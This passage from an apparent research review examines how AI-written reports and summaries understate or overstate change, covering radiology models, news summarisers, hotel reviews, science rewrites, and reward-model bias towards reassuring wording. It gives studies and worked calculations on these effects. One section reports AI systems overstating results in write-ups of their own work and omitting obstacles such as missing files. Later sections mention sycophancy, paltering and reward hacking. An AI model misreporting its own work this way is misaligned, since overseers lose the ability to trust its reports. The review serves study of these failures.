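Another possible cause is that models rely on the earlier report instead of comparing the scans. Patel and Liu tested this by training versions of BrainDiff with different inputs. The overall score below measures how well the kinds of change in the model's reports matched those in the radiologists' reports, where guessing scores 0. The last column is the AUC for telling patients who had worsened from those who had improved.

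| Input | Overall score | Worsened findings found | Worse or better (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scans and earlier report | 0.236 | 44.6% | 0.714 |
| Current scan and earlier report | 0.226 | 50.6% | 0.646 |
| Earlier report only | 0.158 | 41.9% | Not tested |

The version without any scans still found 41.9% of worsened findings, which is not significantly different from the full model's 44.6%. It may have learned which conditions usually get worse. A model can therefore rely on the earlier report without writing "unchanged", and the full model's 44.6% doesn't measure how much worsening it detected in the images. The scans did affect which direction of change the full model reported. When the researchers swapped the two scans, its AUC fell from 0.714 to 0.409, so its reports tended to get the direction backwards.

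In this experiment, the researchers removed almost all descriptions of change from the earlier reports. A hospital that gave a model the original reports might see more copying, because the model could repeat the old report's "stable" as well as its findings.

Scores that reward repetition could make the problem worse by leading developers to choose the wrong model. On a measure of shared medical terms and links, copying the earlier report scored 0.242 at the first hospital, almost the same as BrainDiff's 0.244. At the second hospital, copying scored higher, 0.262 to 0.205. In the CT comparison, the model with the highest score on one measure of similar meaning was among the worst at identifying changes. These results show that such scores can hide the error, but not that using them has made any model write "unchanged" more often.

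### What the model "knows" and what it "says"

A model's probabilities may contain information that doesn't appear in its report. Patel and Liu looked for this in 955 pairs of scans for which the radiologist had reported either worsening or improvement, but not both. They used Rad-Δ to score the direction of change in the model's written report. They then compared how likely the model was to write sentences such as "Interval worsening compared with the prior study" with how likely it was to write matching sentences about improvement.

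After five passes through the training data, BrainDiff's AUC was 0.776 based on its probabilities and 0.647 based on its written reports. Reports that stated no direction of change accounted for about half of the gap. Even for those patients, the probabilities separated worsening from improvement fairly well, with AUCs of 0.71 to 0.74 across the three versions tested. So some reports omitted a change that the model had partly detected.

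In the version the researchers chose, the two figures were nearly equal, at 0.711 and 0.714. The gap closed partly because the reports improved and partly because the probabilities became less informative. The final reports did not reach the 0.776 that had been available earlier.

The test covers only patients whose condition changed, so it measures whether the model can distinguish worsening from improvement, but not change from stability. Patel and Liu found a similar early gap in MAIRA-2 when they trained it further on chest X-rays.

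*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) found a related problem in single scans. Of five models tested on chest X-rays, two never detected a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, though a simple classifier could find signs of it in their internal activity. The study attributes the failure partly to the weakness of that internal signal and partly to its suppression in the output.

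### Writing the change first

Patel and Liu got a large improvement from a small change to the training reports. In the status-first format, each report begins with a line such as "WORSENED. IMPROVED. No other interval change." or "No interval change.", followed by the ordinary report. The model learns to write that line before it describes individual findings, and the researchers remove the line before scoring the report.

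They then added a separate training stage in which the model predicted changes from pairs of scans alone:

| Training | Worsened findings found | Agreement on unchanged patients | Worse or better (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reports | 25.3% | 0.884 | 0.633 |
| Status-first reports | 45.6% | 0.905 | 0.650 |
| Status-first reports and extra stage | 44.6% | 0.915 | 0.714 |

With the same model design and patients, the new format alone raised the share of worsened findings that the model reported from 25.3% to 45.6%. Agreement on unchanged patients also rose slightly, so the model wasn't simply reporting worsening for everyone. But the format hardly helped it tell worsening from improvement, and agreement on changed patients rose only from 0.408 to 0.413. Some of the extra reports of worsening may have been about patients who had improved. The extra training stage did more to help the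 model distinguish worsening from improvement.

A smaller check counted the errors directly. Claude Opus 5.5 compared reports on 50 patients from BrainDiff and from a model trained in the ordinary format with the radiologists' own reports. The average counts per report were:

| Claims in the report | Ordinary format | BrainDiff |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly called a finding stable | 1.17 | 0.77 |
| Reported a change that was wrong or unsupported | 1.09 | 0.96 |
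| Reported a change correctly | 0.23 | 0.47 |

The model trained in the ordinary format made about as many bad claims of change as wrong claims of stability, so it seems more likely to be poor at judging change than to consistently understate it. BrainDiff made fewer wrong claims of stability, but the difference was borderline and the sample was small, at 50 patients.

The benefit also shrank in new settings. In the final tests, BrainDiff identified 51.4% of worsened findings at the first hospital but only 26.4% at the second, which had supplied none of its training data. When the researchers applied a similar method to MAIRA-2, the share rose from 24.1% with ordinary training to 26.3%, a difference that chance could explain.

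Language models also did most of the judging. GPT-6 Sol labelled the reports that trained Rad-Δ, and Rad-Δ then supplied both BrainDiff's training labels and its main scores. A separate labelling model ranked the systems in almost the same order, so BrainDiff is less likely to have won only by matching Rad-Δ's labelling patterns. No radiologist had checked the brain reports.

The larger difficulty in applying these results to text summaries is that the models had to read images. A model may write "unchanged" because it didn't detect the growth or because it detected the growth and didn't report it. Comparing what a model "knows" with what it "says" only partly separates the two. A model that summarises a hospital's quarterly report is given the figures, so the rates of missed worsening on brain scans can't be applied to it.

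### An obvious worsening

Models can report worsening plainly when it is easy to see. Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, gave four models two chest X-rays of a pneumonia patient on the second day of antibiotics. The prompt asked for a report assessing any changes since the earlier X-ray. GPT-5.4 correctly reported "interval worsening of bilateral pneumonia" and described the progression in the right lung as marked. Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus 4.7 and the report's own model, Harrison.Rad 1.5, also reported progression, but Claude wrongly described the left lung as relatively improved.

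This is one case, chosen by a company to demonstrate its product, and Mall and colleagues note that subtler changes are harder. The reference report also describes a large collection of fluid beside the right lung. GPT-5.4 and Gemini described it as small, and Claude reported no definite large collection. "Small" describes the amount of fluid and not a change, but it shows that the five categories leave out size. A score based on them would credit GPT-5.4 with reporting the worsening and ignore the word "small".

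## Whether summarising makes wording softer or stronger

Studies differ on whether AI-written summaries soften what they report. AI summaries of news are usually calmer than the articles, while AI rewrites of scientific findings usually sound more certain than the originals. Both results can be right because the studies measured different things.

Suppose the invented hospital's report contains the sentence "Infections appear to have risen alarmingly, from 40 to 62." Here "alarmingly" sets the tone, "appear to" expresses doubt, and the figures give the size of the change. A summary can change each of these separately:

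| Summary | Tone | Certainty | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Infections rose from 40 to 62." | Calmer | Higher | Kept |
| "Infections rose slightly." | Calmer | Higher | Understated |
| "Alarmingly, infections may have doubled." | Kept | Lower | Overstated |

The first two summaries would count as softer in a study of tone and as stronger in a study of certainty. Neither kind of study would show that only the second summary understates the rise. None of the studies of tone or certainty below checked words that describe change against the numbers, so they can't show how often models understate a change.

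### Calmer news

The best evidence of softening comes from web browsers with built-in AI summaries. In February and March 2026, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, had Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet summarise 13,777 political articles from 15 US news outlets. They used each browser's standard summary function, so they didn't ask for a calmer tone, though the companies' own hidden instructions may have. Automatic classifiers then labelled the emotions in the articles and the 41,331 summaries:

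| Emotion | Reduced, where the article had it | Added, where the article did not |
|---|---|---|
| Negativity | 34.8% | 8.8% |
| Anger | 56.1% | 2.3% |
| Fear | 21.2% | 11.7% |

The gap was smallest for fear, the emotion closest to a warning. Comet reduced fear in 17% of the articles that expressed it and added fear to 14% of those that didn't. For Edge, the figures were 27% and 6%.

On a sample of text, the classifiers matched human labels 85% of the time for negativity, 80% for anger and 74% for fear. Random errors would make about as many summaries look angrier than their articles as calmer. Xia and colleagues found significantly more shifts towards calm for all three emotions, so random errors can't explain the result. The classifiers could still have exaggerated the shift if they scored the dry style of AI summaries as calm.

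A calmer summary can also be more accurate than its article. If a newspaper writes that infections "exploded" from 40 to 41, a summary that replaces "exploded" with "rose" softens the wording but corrects an overstatement. In the browser study, 86.6% of the articles that used clickbait or sensationalism got summaries with neither. But as Xia and colleagues point out, emotional wording can convey how urgent or important a story is. Readers lose that signal when a summary removes the wording.

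In the same study's fact check, only 2.5% of the sentences in an average summary contradicted the article, and another 14.7% contained something the article neither supported nor contradicted. A sentence such as "infections rose slightly" could still pass as a supported fact even if the rise was large.

### Life stories and psychiatrists' notes

A summary can soften a story more by leaving out an event than by using a milder adverb. For *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026), Subbiah, Mian and colleagues had three small language models summarise 154 interviews in which Americans described the chapters of their lives. Three psychology students who worked with the interviews read eight of them in full and judged the summaries. They consistently commented that the models left out or glossed over grave events. The summaries of one interview kept omitting a brother's death. The models also didn't mention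 that a woman had been molested as a child, though she had talked about it at length. They most often listed resilience, family and personal growth as themes.

The prompt probably encouraged uplifting summaries, because it asked the models to focus on how the person finds meaning in life and to list the person's core values. The models also made some people sound worse. One man had described doing well at school before he became addicted, but a summary stated that his entire life had revolved around addiction. Another summary turned a Black interviewee's account of having few positive experiences with white people into "hatred for white people". Subbiah and colleagues conclude that the models shift towards overly positive framing, but their examples also show models simplifying stories to give them a clear theme, whether positive or negative.

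Rewriting medical notes for patients is another task in which softening seems likely. Ozkara Menekseoglu, Weibezahl and colleagues (2026), in *Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite 63 notes in "empathetic language". A gentler tone was therefore what they had asked for, and the errors they found ran in several directions:

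| Psychiatrist's note | Rewritten note | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "No suicidality" | The patient "does not express any suicidal thoughts" | Weaker reassurance, since the original also covers intentions and behaviour |
| The patient feels she sleeps enough but doesn't watch the clock | She feels as if she doesn't sleep | Sounds worse |
| The patient forgot an appointment and apologised | The patient "expressed regret" | Stronger emotion |
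| The urge to self-punish has gone, and the patient no longer takes paracetamol | The patient no longer takes paracetamol | A sign of recovery could be mistaken for stopping a prescribed drug |

None of these errors makes bad news sound milder. For example, where one note recorded an "increase in depression over the year", the model wrote "feeling more depressed over the past year".

In 20 of the notes, three psychiatrists counted 134 errors. The largest group was speculation that the original didn't support (55 errors), and another 13 errors were added emotion. The psychiatrists' agreement fell just short of the usual standard, so the exact counts are uncertain. The study also used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is several generations old. It is good evidence that rewriting can change clinical meaning, but it does little to show that rewriting softens that meaning.

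### Reviews of hotels and products

Quan and Shen (2026), in *Soft Deception by Design*, compared TripAdvisor's AI summaries for 905 US hotels with 96,630 guest reviews. They rated each text with VADER, a program that uses a word list to score text from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive). The summaries averaged 0.94 and the reviews 0.71. The gap was largest for hotels with low ratings or few reviews. Quan and Shen conclude that AI summaries soften negative feedback.

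The scoring method may have caused part of this gap. VADER adds up the scores of a text's words to get a total, *t*, and then converts it to

*t* ÷ √(*t*² + 15)

This formula compresses large totals, so the average of many scores can differ from the score of an average text. Imagine hotels where each happy guest's review has a total of 8 and each unhappy guest's has a total of −8. The reviews then score 0.90 or −0.90. A fair summary's total would equal the average of the reviews' totals, which gives these scores:

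| Happy guests | Average review score | Fair summary's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| 75% | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fair summary looks too positive wherever most guests are happy but some aren't. Quan and Shen found a similarly shaped curve, in which the gap peaks at about 2.5 to 3 stars and falls towards zero at 5. The real summaries may still be too positive. Scoring human-written summaries of the same reviews would show how much of the gap comes from the AI.

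Product reviews give a more mixed picture. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, tested models on Amazon reviews and news interviews. Averaged across the models, 26.42% of summaries changed the sentiment of the source, meaning whether it was positive, neutral or negative overall. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), breaks down the changes for four of the models. Adding up its figures gives the share of summaries that moved each way:

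| Model | Interviews, more positive | Interviews, more negative | Reviews, more positive | Reviews, more negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14.2% | 10.6% | 7.9% | 8.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.6% | 10.3% | 6.5% | 8.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.0% | 10.1% | 7.6% | 7.3% |
| Phi-3 mini | 16.4% | 9.8% | 10.7% | 23.8% |

Summaries of interviews leaned slightly positive. Summaries of reviews leaned little either way, except Phi-3 mini's, which more often made the reviews sound worse. Most changes in reviews were towards neutral, and the most common was from positive to neutral. These models toned down praise more often than criticism, the opposite of what Quan and Shen found for hotels.

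Some of these changes may be labelling errors. GPT-4o mini labelled the sentiment, and Alessa and colleagues told their peer reviewers that its ratings matched customers' star ratings for 92% of 500 reviews. If it mislabelled 8% of all texts at random, it would record a change in about 15% of pairs even if every summary kept the original sentiment. That is close to the 14.5% to 16% recorded on reviews for three of the four models. Labelling errors probably account for fewer changes than this, because a text that is hard to label often has a summary that is hard to label in the same way.

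Alessa and colleagues also tested whether a change in sentiment affects readers. They chose cases in which a model had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive summary. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people took part. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the original reviews. The paper describes this as "32% more likely" to buy, but the difference is 32 percentage points, a relative increase of about 62%. Readers of the summaries were also willing to pay 4.5% more.

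The experiment shows that a large change in wording can affect decisions, but not how much AI summaries affect shoppers overall, because the researchers picked extreme examples and most summaries kept the review's sentiment.

### The same needs in a man and a woman

A model might soften bad news for some people and not for others. *Evaluating gender bias in Large Language Models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) tested this with records of 617 older people who received care from a London local authority. Rickman made a second version of each record with only the person's gender changed, so that "Mrs Smith" with reduced mobility became "Mr Smith" with the same problem. Four models summarised both versions at six length settings, producing 29,616 summaries, or 14,808 matched pairs.

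Google's Gemma described men's health problems more directly than women's, used more words about men's physical and mental health, and downplayed women's needs more often. Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant difference between men and women. Both were small models from 2024, so the results are a poor guide to today's systems, but they show that models of similar age and size can behave differently on the same records.

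The matched records rule out differences in the sources as an explanation. But the main tests compare summaries of men with summaries of women, so they can't show how far either set departs from the original records. Gemma's summaries might understate women's needs, overstate men's, or do both. Where care is allocated by need, any of these could put women at a disadvantage.

Rickman's results also show how unreliable sentiment scores can be. Both sentiment programs in the study rated Gemma's summaries of women as more positive, but across all the summaries their scores were barely correlated (0.09). One program rated longer summaries as more positive, while the other rated them as more negative. Rickman rejected a third program because it scored the original records differently depending on whether they described a man or a woman. Anyone who uses such a program to look for softening should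 first test it on pairs of texts that ought to score the same.

### Findings that sound more certain

Models tend to strengthen claims when they rewrite scientific and medical findings. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models rewrite 397 sentences from scientific papers and 800 from chest X-ray reports. The models paraphrased every sentence, and also rewrote the scientific ones as if for *The New York Times* and simplified the medical ones for patients. One X-ray report listed a chronic lung disease among the possible explanations for extra space behind the breastbone, but a paraphrase by Qwen3 8B gave the disease as the cause.

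To measure such shifts, the researchers had GPT-5.4 mini choose whether each original or its rewrite sounded more certain, without telling it which was which. They repeated each comparison with the texts in the opposite order, because models can favour whichever text comes first. If the model chose a different text the second time, they counted the pair as a tie.

The table shows how many times certainty went up for each time it went down. A value above 1 means the model strengthened claims more often than it weakened them.

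| Model | Scientific findings | X-ray findings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Most of the ratios fall between 1.5 and 2. Llama 3.3 is the clearest exception, since it weakened X-ray findings more often than it strengthened them.

Larger models from the same companies did not all lean the same way either. These are the shares of rewrites in which the largest model tested from each company raised or lowered certainty:

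| Model | News, raised | News, lowered | X-ray paraphrase, raised | X-ray paraphrase, lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% | 16.2% | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% | 17.4% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% | 15.5% | 3.1% |

GPT-5.4 lowered certainty twice as often as it raised it when rewriting science as news, but did the reverse with X-ray findings. A tester who checked only one kind of document would therefore misjudge the model.

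Some strengthening is expected when the original is very tentative, because it can hardly be made weaker. Belem and colleagues allowed for this by comparing equal numbers of tentative and confident sentences. On scientific findings, every model except GPT-5.4 nano strengthened 50% to 75% of the tentative sentences, while the models weakened 20% to 50% of the confident ones. The rewrites therefore tended towards moderate confidence, but strengthening was more common than weakening.

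Certainty is hard to judge. When 129 people compared 240 of the pairs, their agreement was only about 0.25, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. GPT-5.4 mini's choices had a correlation of 0.47 with the group's average, compared with 0.34 for a typical person's. Its judgement of a single sentence is not very reliable, but its averages over hundreds of sentences are more useful.

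Journalists also strengthen scientific claims. The same judge found a change in certainty in 23.9% of human-written news versions of the findings, compared with 44.3% to 75.3% of the five models' news rewrites. The comparison is rough because the journalists had more context and weren't following the same instructions.

The researchers also tested longer texts, which are closer to what people usually ask a model to summarise. For 500 academic abstracts, the models raised the certainty of claims 3.1 to 11.3 times as often as they lowered it. Between 15% and 25% of the claims the judge could match to the original had changed. For full X-ray reports, 2% to 5% had changed, and one model weakened findings slightly more often than it strengthened them. The team has not yet checked this method against human judgements as thoroughly as the one for single sentences.

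### Repeated rewriting and better prompts

People often use one AI-written text as the source for another, so a small shift in wording could grow. To test this, Belem and colleagues had each model repeatedly paraphrase its own output, producing five successive versions. For scientific findings, most of the change came in the first version. For X-ray findings, claims kept getting stronger. Claude Haiku 4.5's first version was more certain than the original in 20% of cases, and its fifth in 40%. The share of weakened claims hardly changed. The X-ray sentences contained about three times as many words expressing doubt, so the models may have had more to remove at each step.

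Better prompts only partly helped. When the researchers added instructions to preserve meaning, avoid unsupported content and keep the original level of certainty, the share of rewrites with changed certainty fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for scientific paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news. The instruction about certainty also brought increases and decreases in certainty roughly into balance. A tester who checked only that balance would think the problem was nearly solved, even though about 40% of the rewrites still changed the level of certainty.

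Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They looked for conclusions that were broader than the original, such as "the drug reduces pain" where the text said "the drug reduced pain in these patients". The models' summaries were nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to contain broad generalisations. Overgeneralised conclusions were nearly twice as likely when the researchers asked the models to avoid inaccuracies as when they simply asked for a summary.

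These results are compatible because breadth and certainty are different properties of a claim. They suggest that a prompt should name the specific error to avoid. An instruction to keep the original certainty is more definite than a request for accuracy, which can be interpreted in several ways.

### Spin that was already in the source

A summary may be misleading because it repeats a misleading source. Medical researchers sometimes "spin" a disappointing trial by presenting it as more successful than it was, for example by leading with a minor benefit when the treatment failed its main test. In *Caught in the Web of Words*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how 22 language models interpret abstracts with and without spin. They found that all the models were more susceptible to spin than human readers, and saw signs that models carry it over into summaries for the general public, although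 the models could usually recognise spin when asked.

A summary that repeats spin from an abstract matches the abstract but misrepresents the trial. To find out where the problem began, a checker has to compare the summary with the abstract, then the abstract with the trial's results. A checker who compared only the summary with the results would blame the model for wording that the researchers chose.

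Business and hospital reports can also make it unclear whether the source or the model softened the wording. Suppose a hospital's report calls infections "broadly stable" above a table that shows a rise from 40 to 62. A model that copies the phrase understates the change, but the hospital introduced the error and the model failed to correct it. An audit should record such cases separately from those in which the model chose the phrase itself. Otherwise, a system that summarises many reassuring reports will seem to soften more than one that summarises blunt ones.

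### Models' reports on their own work

AI systems increasingly report on their own work, and these reports can make the work sound better than it was. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) had two models try to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, but their write-ups overstated the results.

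Omissions can have a similar effect. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI reports that in two of its tests, the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

A summary can make work look more successful by overstating a result, which strengthens a claim, or by leaving out an obstacle, which softens a problem. A tester who asks only whether a model's wording is "soft" or "strong" would classify these as opposite errors and could miss their shared effect. Sorting change words by whether they describe good or bad news, as in the test that swaps the two periods, would reveal it.

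## Whether reward models favour reassuring wording

A language model could pick up a habit of softening bad news when developers train it to earn high scores from a reward model. The explanation has three steps:

1. A judge compares two summaries that differ in a few words, such as "Infections were broadly stable" and "Infections rose sharply". The judge doesn't check the figures and picks the calmer summary slightly more often.
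2. The reward model learns from many such choices to give calm wording a slightly higher score.
3. Training makes the language model write more of whatever scores well, so a slight preference becomes a strong habit.

The studies below provide evidence about single steps in the argument, and mostly about other kinds of wording. None of them compared the words used to describe a change with the numbers behind it.

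### How a slight preference could become a strong habit

Developers commonly fit a reward model's scores with the Bradley–Terry formula, in which only the gap between two scores matters. If one answer scores *a* and the other scores *b*, the probability that a judge prefers the first is

1 ÷ [1 + exp(*b* − *a*)]

When two summaries have equal scores, the formula puts the chance that judges choose either one at 50%. If a softened summary scores 0.4 higher than an accurate one, its chance rises to about 60%, so judges would still choose the accurate summary in about 40 of 100 comparisons.

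Developers then train the language model to earn high scores without moving too far from its original behaviour. A number called β sets how strongly the training holds the model back. If the training works perfectly, each answer's new probability is

old probability × exp(reward ÷ β) ÷ *Z*

where *Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. With a β of 0.2, a gap of 0.4 multiplies the odds of the softened wording by exp(2), or about 7.4. A model that used softened wording 20% of the time had odds of 1 to 4. The new odds are about 1.85 to 1, so it now uses softened wording about 65% of the time.

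The result depends heavily on β and on how often the model softened its wording to begin with:

| Share softened before training | β = 1 | β = 0.4 | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 3% | 7% |
| 20% | 27% | 40% | 65% |
| 50% | 60% | 73% | 88% |

The judges' preference is 60% in every cell. The table assumes that softening always adds exactly 0.4 to the score and that the answers are otherwise identical. Real training would match these assumptions only roughly.

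Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the general conditions for this kind of amplification. They study sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, but their mathematics applies to any behaviour an answer either has or lacks. The behaviour becomes more common if exp(reward ÷ β) is higher on average for answers that have it than for answers that lack it. (Their formulas use β for the reciprocal of the number above, so a larger β there means stronger training.) Comparing the average rewards is enough when training is gentle, but when it is strong, a few answers with extremely high scores can determine whether the behaviour becomes more common.

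Winning most comparisons doesn't guarantee a summary a higher reward. Suppose developers compare one softened summary with ten plainer ones. Judges prefer it 60% of the time against each of the first nine, but only 2% of the time against the tenth, which prints both figures and so makes the error obvious. The softened summary wins 54% of all comparisons. But Bradley–Terry scores depend on the logarithm of the odds, which is 0.41 for each of the first nine pairs and −3.89 for the tenth. The average is about −0.02, so light training would make softening slightly rarer. A few judges who check the figures could therefore do a lot to reduce softening, if they see pairs in which the error is easy to spot.

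Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, the reward models scored 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. The researchers then had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. As they increased the number of answers, agreement became more common on the questions where the reward favoured it and less common on the others.

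These results support the third step, but they also show that the same training pressure can push a model towards the truth, as it did on most of these questions. They apply only partly to summaries, because a plain request to summarise a report contains no opinion to agree with. A tester could compare a plain request with one that does contain an opinion, such as "Summarise this report, which shows that infections are under control".

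### Vagueness, positive words and flattery

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) provide the closest evidence on soft wording. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, they tested whether reward models favour vague answers. They had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to make it vaguer, then rewrite the result to make it specific again. They compared the two rewrites and left out the original, so that both answers had been rewritten by GPT-4o. The test used 100 questions about research on language technology.

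Four reward models chose the vague answer about 61% of the time on average, far more often than people did, and disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. However, the three people who judged vagueness were authors of the study, because the questions needed expert knowledge, so they knew the study's aim.

For the study's "vague" answers, GPT-4o was told to touch on many aspects of a topic without giving detail on any of them. A hospital summary in that style might mention infections, waits, staffing and falls without a figure for any of them, while "Infections were broadly stable" makes one definite claim. Layout may also explain part of the result. The vague answer in the study's published example runs through eight labelled topics, and in a separate test the same reward models chose the more structured answer 89.5% of the time.

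The study does show that reward models can favour a feature that people don't. Across the five features it tested, which also included length and flattery, a feature's presence had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. A calm style could therefore score higher even if human judges didn't prefer it.

Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced the bias by adding training examples. They took pairs in which neither answer was vague, had GPT-4o make the losing answer vague, and trained the reward models to keep preferring the winner. After training on 500 such pairs each for vagueness, length and jargon, the models chose vague answers 38.5% of the time, down from about 61%. Their scores on a general test of reward models fell by only about 0.9% on average.

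A developer could build similar pairs for words that describe change by replacing "rose sharply" with "edged up" in the losing summary. But the vague answers were meant to be worse every time, whereas a mild word is sometimes the right one, so a reward model trained only on these pairs might learn to penalise "edged up" everywhere. The developer would also need pairs in which the change was small and "rose sharply" was the mistake.

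Another possibility is that reward models simply favour positive words. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every word and word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Positive words scored higher, as they should, but negative words scored higher when the researchers asked for the worst thing ever.

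So whether the reward models favoured cheerful words depended on the question. In the same way, a manager who asks "How are we doing?" could steer a model towards reassuring words, and one who asks "What are the main problems?" could steer it towards alarming ones. This is a guess based on one-word answers, which have no source to misreport.

Christian and colleagues also found that more common words tended to score higher, and in some models this held even after the researchers controlled for how positive the words were. A common word like "stable" could therefore outscore a rarer one like "surged" for reasons unrelated to reassurance. Rankings also differed widely between models. One model ranked "LOVE" first, while another from the same developer ranked "freedom" first, so a result from one reward model may not hold for another.

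Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, built a reward that lets a developer see which behaviours it favours. They turned the constitution that Anthropic publishes for Claude into 329 separately scored behaviours and used 89 of them in their experiments. Three open models each scored a set of answers on these behaviours and ranked the answers by how well they followed the constitution. The researchers then found the weights on the 89 scores that best predicted each model's rankings.

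The constitution discourages sycophancy, but sycophancy had a positive weight in the rankings by Google's Gemma 3 12B. Its weight was near zero for Alibaba's Qwen3 14B and negative for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. The judges in this study were AI models, so the first step of the hypothesis doesn't depend on human taste. Written instructions also don't always remove an unwanted preference, though only one of the three models had it.

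The researchers tried two remedies. The first subtracted a penalty for sycophancy from the reward. They trained models on the answers that scored highest with the penalty included, then asked the models to rate texts that the user claimed to like or dislike. The penalty substantially reduced the difference between ratings of liked and disliked texts in all three models. The second remedy constrained the signs of the weights so that a behaviour the constitution discourages could never add to the reward, and it gave similar results.

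The sycophancy penalty also covered the opposite fault, "performative independence", in which a model disagrees with the user for show. A reward for summaries could likewise score understatement and overstatement separately and give neither a positive weight. Penalising only overstatement might push a model towards mild wording, because the reward would include no penalty for understatement.

### Reward models also prefer direct answers

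*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence that seems to point the other way. The researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some right and wrong answers to questions on mathematics, general knowledge and other subjects. A good reward model should score a wrong answer higher when it admits doubt, but all five models they tested scored it lower. Adding the phrase to the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%.

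A summary can soften a change without expressing doubt, so this result is not strong evidence against the hypothesis. "Infections rose slightly" is as direct as "Infections rose sharply", and more reassuring. The experiment suggests that "Infections may have risen" would score worse than either, but it gives no reason to expect "slightly" or "sharply" to win. The preference for directness also fits the finding by Belem and colleagues that when models rewrite scientific and medical claims, they make them sound more certain more often than they make them sound less certain.

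A reward model that penalises uncertainty could encourage understatement when the data are weak. For example, the hospital's counts of falls are too small to show whether the risk changed, but the model might score "Falls were stable" above an admission of that uncertainty. It might equally give a high score to "Falls rose sharply", so the penalty would favour a definite claim in either direction.

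Fein and colleagues' remedy works inside the reward model. They recorded its internal activity, a long list of numbers, for answers with and without the expression of doubt. The difference between the two averages gave a direction, *p*, associated with doubt. They then removed that direction from the activity, *h*, before the model computed its score:

*h* − (*p* · *h*)*p*

where *p* has length 1 and *p* · *h* measures how much of *h* lies along it. The corrected models preferred doubtful wording more often when they had the answer wrong and still preferred direct wording when they had it right. Their average accuracy on a general test stayed at 70.1%.

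The same method failed for sycophancy because it could not reduce agreement with users who were wrong without side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right. Understatement may be similar, since whether "stable" is a fault depends on the figures. Removing everything the reward model associates with calm wording would also penalise correct uses of the word.

The study also found that developers had overcorrected several newer reward models, which they had trained to stop favouring long answers and which marked down correct answers for being long. Anyone who trains a reward model against understatement should therefore check whether it has started to favour exaggeration.

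### Whether rewarded wording spreads

Reward models could favour calm wording without much affecting what language models write, but *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) offers some evidence that rewarded wording does spread. For a model trained on moral dilemmas, the paper compares how strongly the reward favoured each feature of the model's style with how much that feature changed. The correlation was 0.61, where 1 would be a perfect match. Among features with a clear link to the reward, 82% moved in the rewarded direction. The model's answers became more direct and categorical, which is again little evidence about the use of "slightly". Bullet points also spread, even though the reward slightly disfavoured them, so a style can become more common for other reasons.

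*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that training on human feedback made AI assistants more prone to paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. "Vacancies rose by 3 percentage points" could be an example if the writer leaves out the starting figure to hide that vacancies doubled. The paper's finding is one of the few that link such training to paltering, but it concerns assistants in general, not summaries of figures.

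*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes adding penalties during training as a model finds new ways to earn a high score without writing better answers. The model writes supportive replies to people trying out techniques. One penalty, added at step 182, is for "Excessive reassurance about low stakes", such as several sentences telling people that they don't have to do a technique perfectly. This suggests that a model can learn to reassure too much when it is trained to score well on a reward model. However, the penalty is mostly aimed at padding, and encouraging someone is different from misreporting a number.

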